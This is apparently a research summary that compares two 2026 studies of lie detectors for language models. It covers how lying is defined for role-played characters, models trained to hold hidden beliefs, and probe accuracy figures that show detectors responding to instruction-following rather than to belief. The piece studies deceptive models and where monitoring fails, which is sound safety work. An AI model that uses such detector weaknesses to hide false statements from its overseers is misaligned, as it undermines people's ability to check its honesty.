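Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether a model playing a character is lying. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false in the context where it makes the statement. A model playing a flat-earther therefore isn't lying when it says the earth is flat, provided it has sincerely adopted the character's view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the statement with what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that standard, the same claim is a lie however completely the model has taken on the role.

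Von Klinski and colleagues cite safety as their reason, since the user receives the same false information in either case. That is a good reason to flag the statement but a weaker one to call it a lie, especially if the user asked for the performance.

The stricter definition used by Cooney and colleagues is harder to apply. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned to say it automatically. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chains of thought. They admit that this is partly circular, since showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, and their test can include only lies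 that some method can expose.

A widely used activation probe did little better than chance on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which the chain of thought showed the belief.

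Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether detectors track the assistant's belief or the character's. They placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character, such as a flat-earther. One detector, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" On Llama 3.3 70B, this detector ranked true answers above false ones 90% of the time when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but 33% of the time when both followed the same prompt.

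Two other tests suggest that the detector was responding largely to whether the model was following instructions, rather than tracking the character's belief as it appeared to. When the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it, the detector still favoured the truth 99% of the time. When the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, the detector favoured the truth only 14% of the time.

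Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples where the true answer disobeys the instructions. It did much better, ranking true answers higher 98% of the time under a shared character prompt. But the researchers had discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, what the assistant believes is always true, so the result can't show whether the probe detects truth or the assistant's beliefs. To find out, they would need questions on which the assistant is sincerely mistaken.
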